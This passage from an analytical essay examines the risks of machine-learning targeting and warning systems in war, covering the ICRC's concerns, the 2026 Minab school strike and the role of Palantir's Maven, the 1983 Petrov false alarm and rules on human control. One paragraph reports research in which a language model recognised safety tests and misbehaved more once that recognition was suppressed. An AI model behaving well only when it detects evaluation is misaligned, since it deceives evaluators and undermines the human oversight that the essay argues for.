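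The argument is much stronger when a model has to identify targets on the ground. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect victims of war, commissioned a study of military decision-support systems and published it with its own observations. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that machine learning can produce types of error that testers can't anticipate, and that these can carry over into every later step of an analysis. It also expects opponents to behave deceptively in ways that quickly make training data obsolete.

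Once an enemy discovers that a detector using the gravel rule misses tanks on grass, it will park all its tanks on grass, and the detector's worst-group accuracy of 0% will matter more than its 95% average. The enemy can do this without knowing what the cue is, by trying different hiding places and continuing to use the ones that work. A Ukrainian interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged.

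Language models can respond to cues that they are being tested. CNAS reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80% of runs of some safety evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, it will behave well in every test it recognises, but may not when deployed. These results are from a 2025 model, but any evaluation of a newer one has to rule out the same problem.

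Others think such warnings are overstated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) discusses studies in which unmodified language models, when asked about international crises, escalated unpredictably and often ended up using nuclear weapons. In its own study, simply telling a model to "be cautious" or to consider de-escalation made it significantly less aggressive. It argues that a model built for the purpose would do better still, and that extreme scepticism would give an advantage to less scrupulous competitors.

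This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the earlier studies as a forecast of what a carefully designed military system would do. It is less reassuring about hidden cues, because if a few words in the instructions can greatly change a model's advice on nuclear war, other wording might change it too, including wording nobody has thought to test. The same article also expresses doubt that enough data exist to build a trustworthy autonomous air-defence network on a larger scale than Israel's Iron Dome. It recommends that the Pentagon evaluate vendors' claims independently, introduce systems in stages and monitor their performance. These measures are a large part of the further assurance that the argument requires.

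Data about civilian emergencies are scarce for a similar reason, although these emergencies usually involve no enemy. A model that monitors a power grid may have been trained on years of normal operation but only a handful of major failures.

### Explanations and well-trained teams

If tests can't rule out a failure, much depends on whether the people using the model can catch it. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output. It worries that if a system merges many steps of analysis into one recommendation, the user can only approve or reject it.

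Wood believes that explanations will help engineers much more than soldiers. Engineers can use them to find faults before a system goes into service and to investigate accidents afterwards. Soldiers have little time to read them, and a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error. Wood cites two almost identical heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Explanations could make matters worse if commanders treated them as a formality or assumed that anyone could operate a system that explains itself.

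Wood proposes instead that people and machines train together for a long time, as dogs and their handlers do in armies. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do, but a handler is better at predicting what their own dog will do next. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, but couldn't teach a stranger to do so with a written description. He also blames poor teamwork between people and machines for the USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and doubts that more explanation would have prevented it.

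Much of this is convincing, and the experiments with saliency maps support his doubts about explanations. But familiarity has the same limitation as testing, because a handler learns only from situations that have already occurred. Two years of success with a tank detector on gravel would not prepare a crew for using it on grass. Even von Osten, who knew Clever Hans better than anyone else, didn't realize that the horse was watching his head.

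Training can help if it shows the crew where the detector fails. Instructors could move the vehicles, change the sensor or replace the background. Wood's proposal allows for this, since he expects developers to look for problems as hard as they can and to train systems in as many complicated situations as possible. A crew trained this way may learn to distrust the detector on unfamiliar ground without finding out which cue it relied on. The crew would still be unprepared for changes the instructors had not imagined.

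### Legal duties and the cost of delay

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. An attack is also unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

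According to the ICRC, people must make these judgements and remain responsible for them whatever software they use. Commanders must assess the available information from all sources, so one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends destroying it with artillery. The 85% figure could be badly wrong for this vehicle even if it is accurate for vehicles like those in the training data. A commander who accepted the figure without question would be treating the model's confidence as an answer to the legal question.

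These duties can also be a reason to use AI. The ICRC accepts that a well-designed system may help commanders consider more information. If a model is good at spotting schools in satellite images and takes a few minutes to use, a commander who doesn't use it may have failed to take a feasible precaution.

There is also a case for accepting some risk of error to move faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hill and Blair cite a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed down because they kept questioning the AI's recommendations. An army that hesitates may lose soldiers or the war, and defeat can be terrible for civilians too. On this view, the fourth premise leaves out some of the irreversible harm, because people can also die as a result of a decision not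 to attack.

Waiting can be dangerous, but the danger varies enormously between decisions. The crew of a ship may have seconds to stop a missile, while a building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait for a new photograph. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Striking quickly does not always win a war either. O'Connor reports that the United States struck 13,000 targets in the first month of its 2026 war on Iran. By July, the American commander reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in November. For many of those targets, an extra day of checking would probably have done little harm.

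### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved.

The reports agree that old intelligence was a major cause. The New York Times (2026) found that the school building had been fenced off from a neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that it had lost its watchtowers and gained public entrances and a sports field. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war, data that still labelled the building as a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst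 had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's intelligence systems were poorly connected.

AI's role is disputed. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed ways to carry out attacks. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. O'Connor mentions reports that blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence.

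*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a different account from former officials and other sources. They said the site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because the old list described it as military.

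As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Iran school strike, according to O'Connor. An official cited in a KEYT report said investigators had sent the findings to Central Command in April, and attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that lawmakers were demanding the findings' release, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

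No public finding attributes the strike to a hidden correlation, so Minab is not evidence for the first premise. An outdated database entry is an error that somebody could have corrected, and a person using the same record without a model would have repeated it. The case is more relevant to oversight. If Maven and the reviewers both used the old record, their agreement added almost no evidence, because neither had an independent source. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument applies whether or not AI was involved.

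Albergotti suggests that more AI might have saved the school. A closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed it, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. It is plausible that a search program would have found the school, but less certain that an image model would have identified it correctly. An image model might classify a building partly by its surroundings, and so mistake a school beside a military base for part of the base. Developers could check for this error by testing the model separately on schools and clinics that used to be military buildings, which are probably so rare that errors on them would hardly affect an average score.

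Minab was also a fixed target. Independent evidence was available, and waiting would have carried little risk. According to Albergotti's sources, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. For those, the model's classification of an image matters more, and the target may disappear while someone looks for a second source. The risk from a hidden cue and the risk from waiting are therefore both high in these cases, and a general rule against relying on models won't resolve them. A commander needs to know how the detector performs on the kind of vehicle and terrain involved, and how badly a mistake would harm people nearby.

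### Nuclear early warning

In September 1983, the satellites in the Soviet missile early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The satellite system did not use machine learning, but it failed in a situation its designers had not prepared it for.

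A model trained to detect nuclear attacks would have no recordings of a real large-scale attack. Its examples of attacks would have to come from simulations and missile tests, while its examples of peace would come from ordinary operation. Any difference between simulated and real signals would then predict the label perfectly, as the source of the X-rays did in many early COVID-19 collections. The model could score well in every exercise and still miss a real attack, or raise an alarm when a faulty sensor produced a signal resembling a simulated one.

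Real attacks are also so rare that even a very reliable alarm is probably false. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day, f the chance of a false alarm from one system, and r the chance that a second system repeats that false alarm. If both systems detect every attack, then when both raise an alarm,

P(attack) ≈ a / (a + f·r)

Take a as one in a million and f as one in 10,000, or about one false alarm every 27 years. (These values are invented.) A single alarm then means a 1% chance of attack. How much a second alarm adds depends on whether the systems can fail together:

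| Chance that the second system repeats a false alarm | Chance of attack when both raise an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |

Two models trained on the same simulations could easily belong in the bottom row, even if their designs differed completely. This is a serious problem for Hill and Blair's idea of trusting models that agree. An officer who took the errors to be independent would be 99% sure of an attack when the real chance was 2%.

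A model might also prevent false alarms. One that had learned what sunlight on clouds looks like might have dismissed the alarm in 1983. Using a model to question an alarm seems safer than using it to confirm one, though wrongly dismissing a real attack could also be disastrous. The harm would depend partly on the country's weapons. A government whose submarines could retaliate after an attack can wait for other evidence, but one that expects to lose all its missiles in the first strike is under pressure to launch immediately. The ICRC warns that faster decisions are dangerous at this level too, because leaders' responses to a machine's analysis can start or prevent a war.

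### Rules on testing and human control

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and measures to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. These requirements address the second premise directly, but testers can only try the countermeasures they have thought of. Because the directive is about weapons, most of it probably doesn't apply to a program that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a strike with a separate weapon.

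China and the United States have both endorsed human control in general terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This affirmation does not settle how far a model may shape the warning behind that decision. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In China's account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

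Human involvement may not be enough to prevent a mistake like the one in Minab. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school, according to EconoTimes. If he is right, the strike would have satisfied a rule requiring human involvement. A stricter rule would also require that person to check the target against recent evidence from a source the software had not used.
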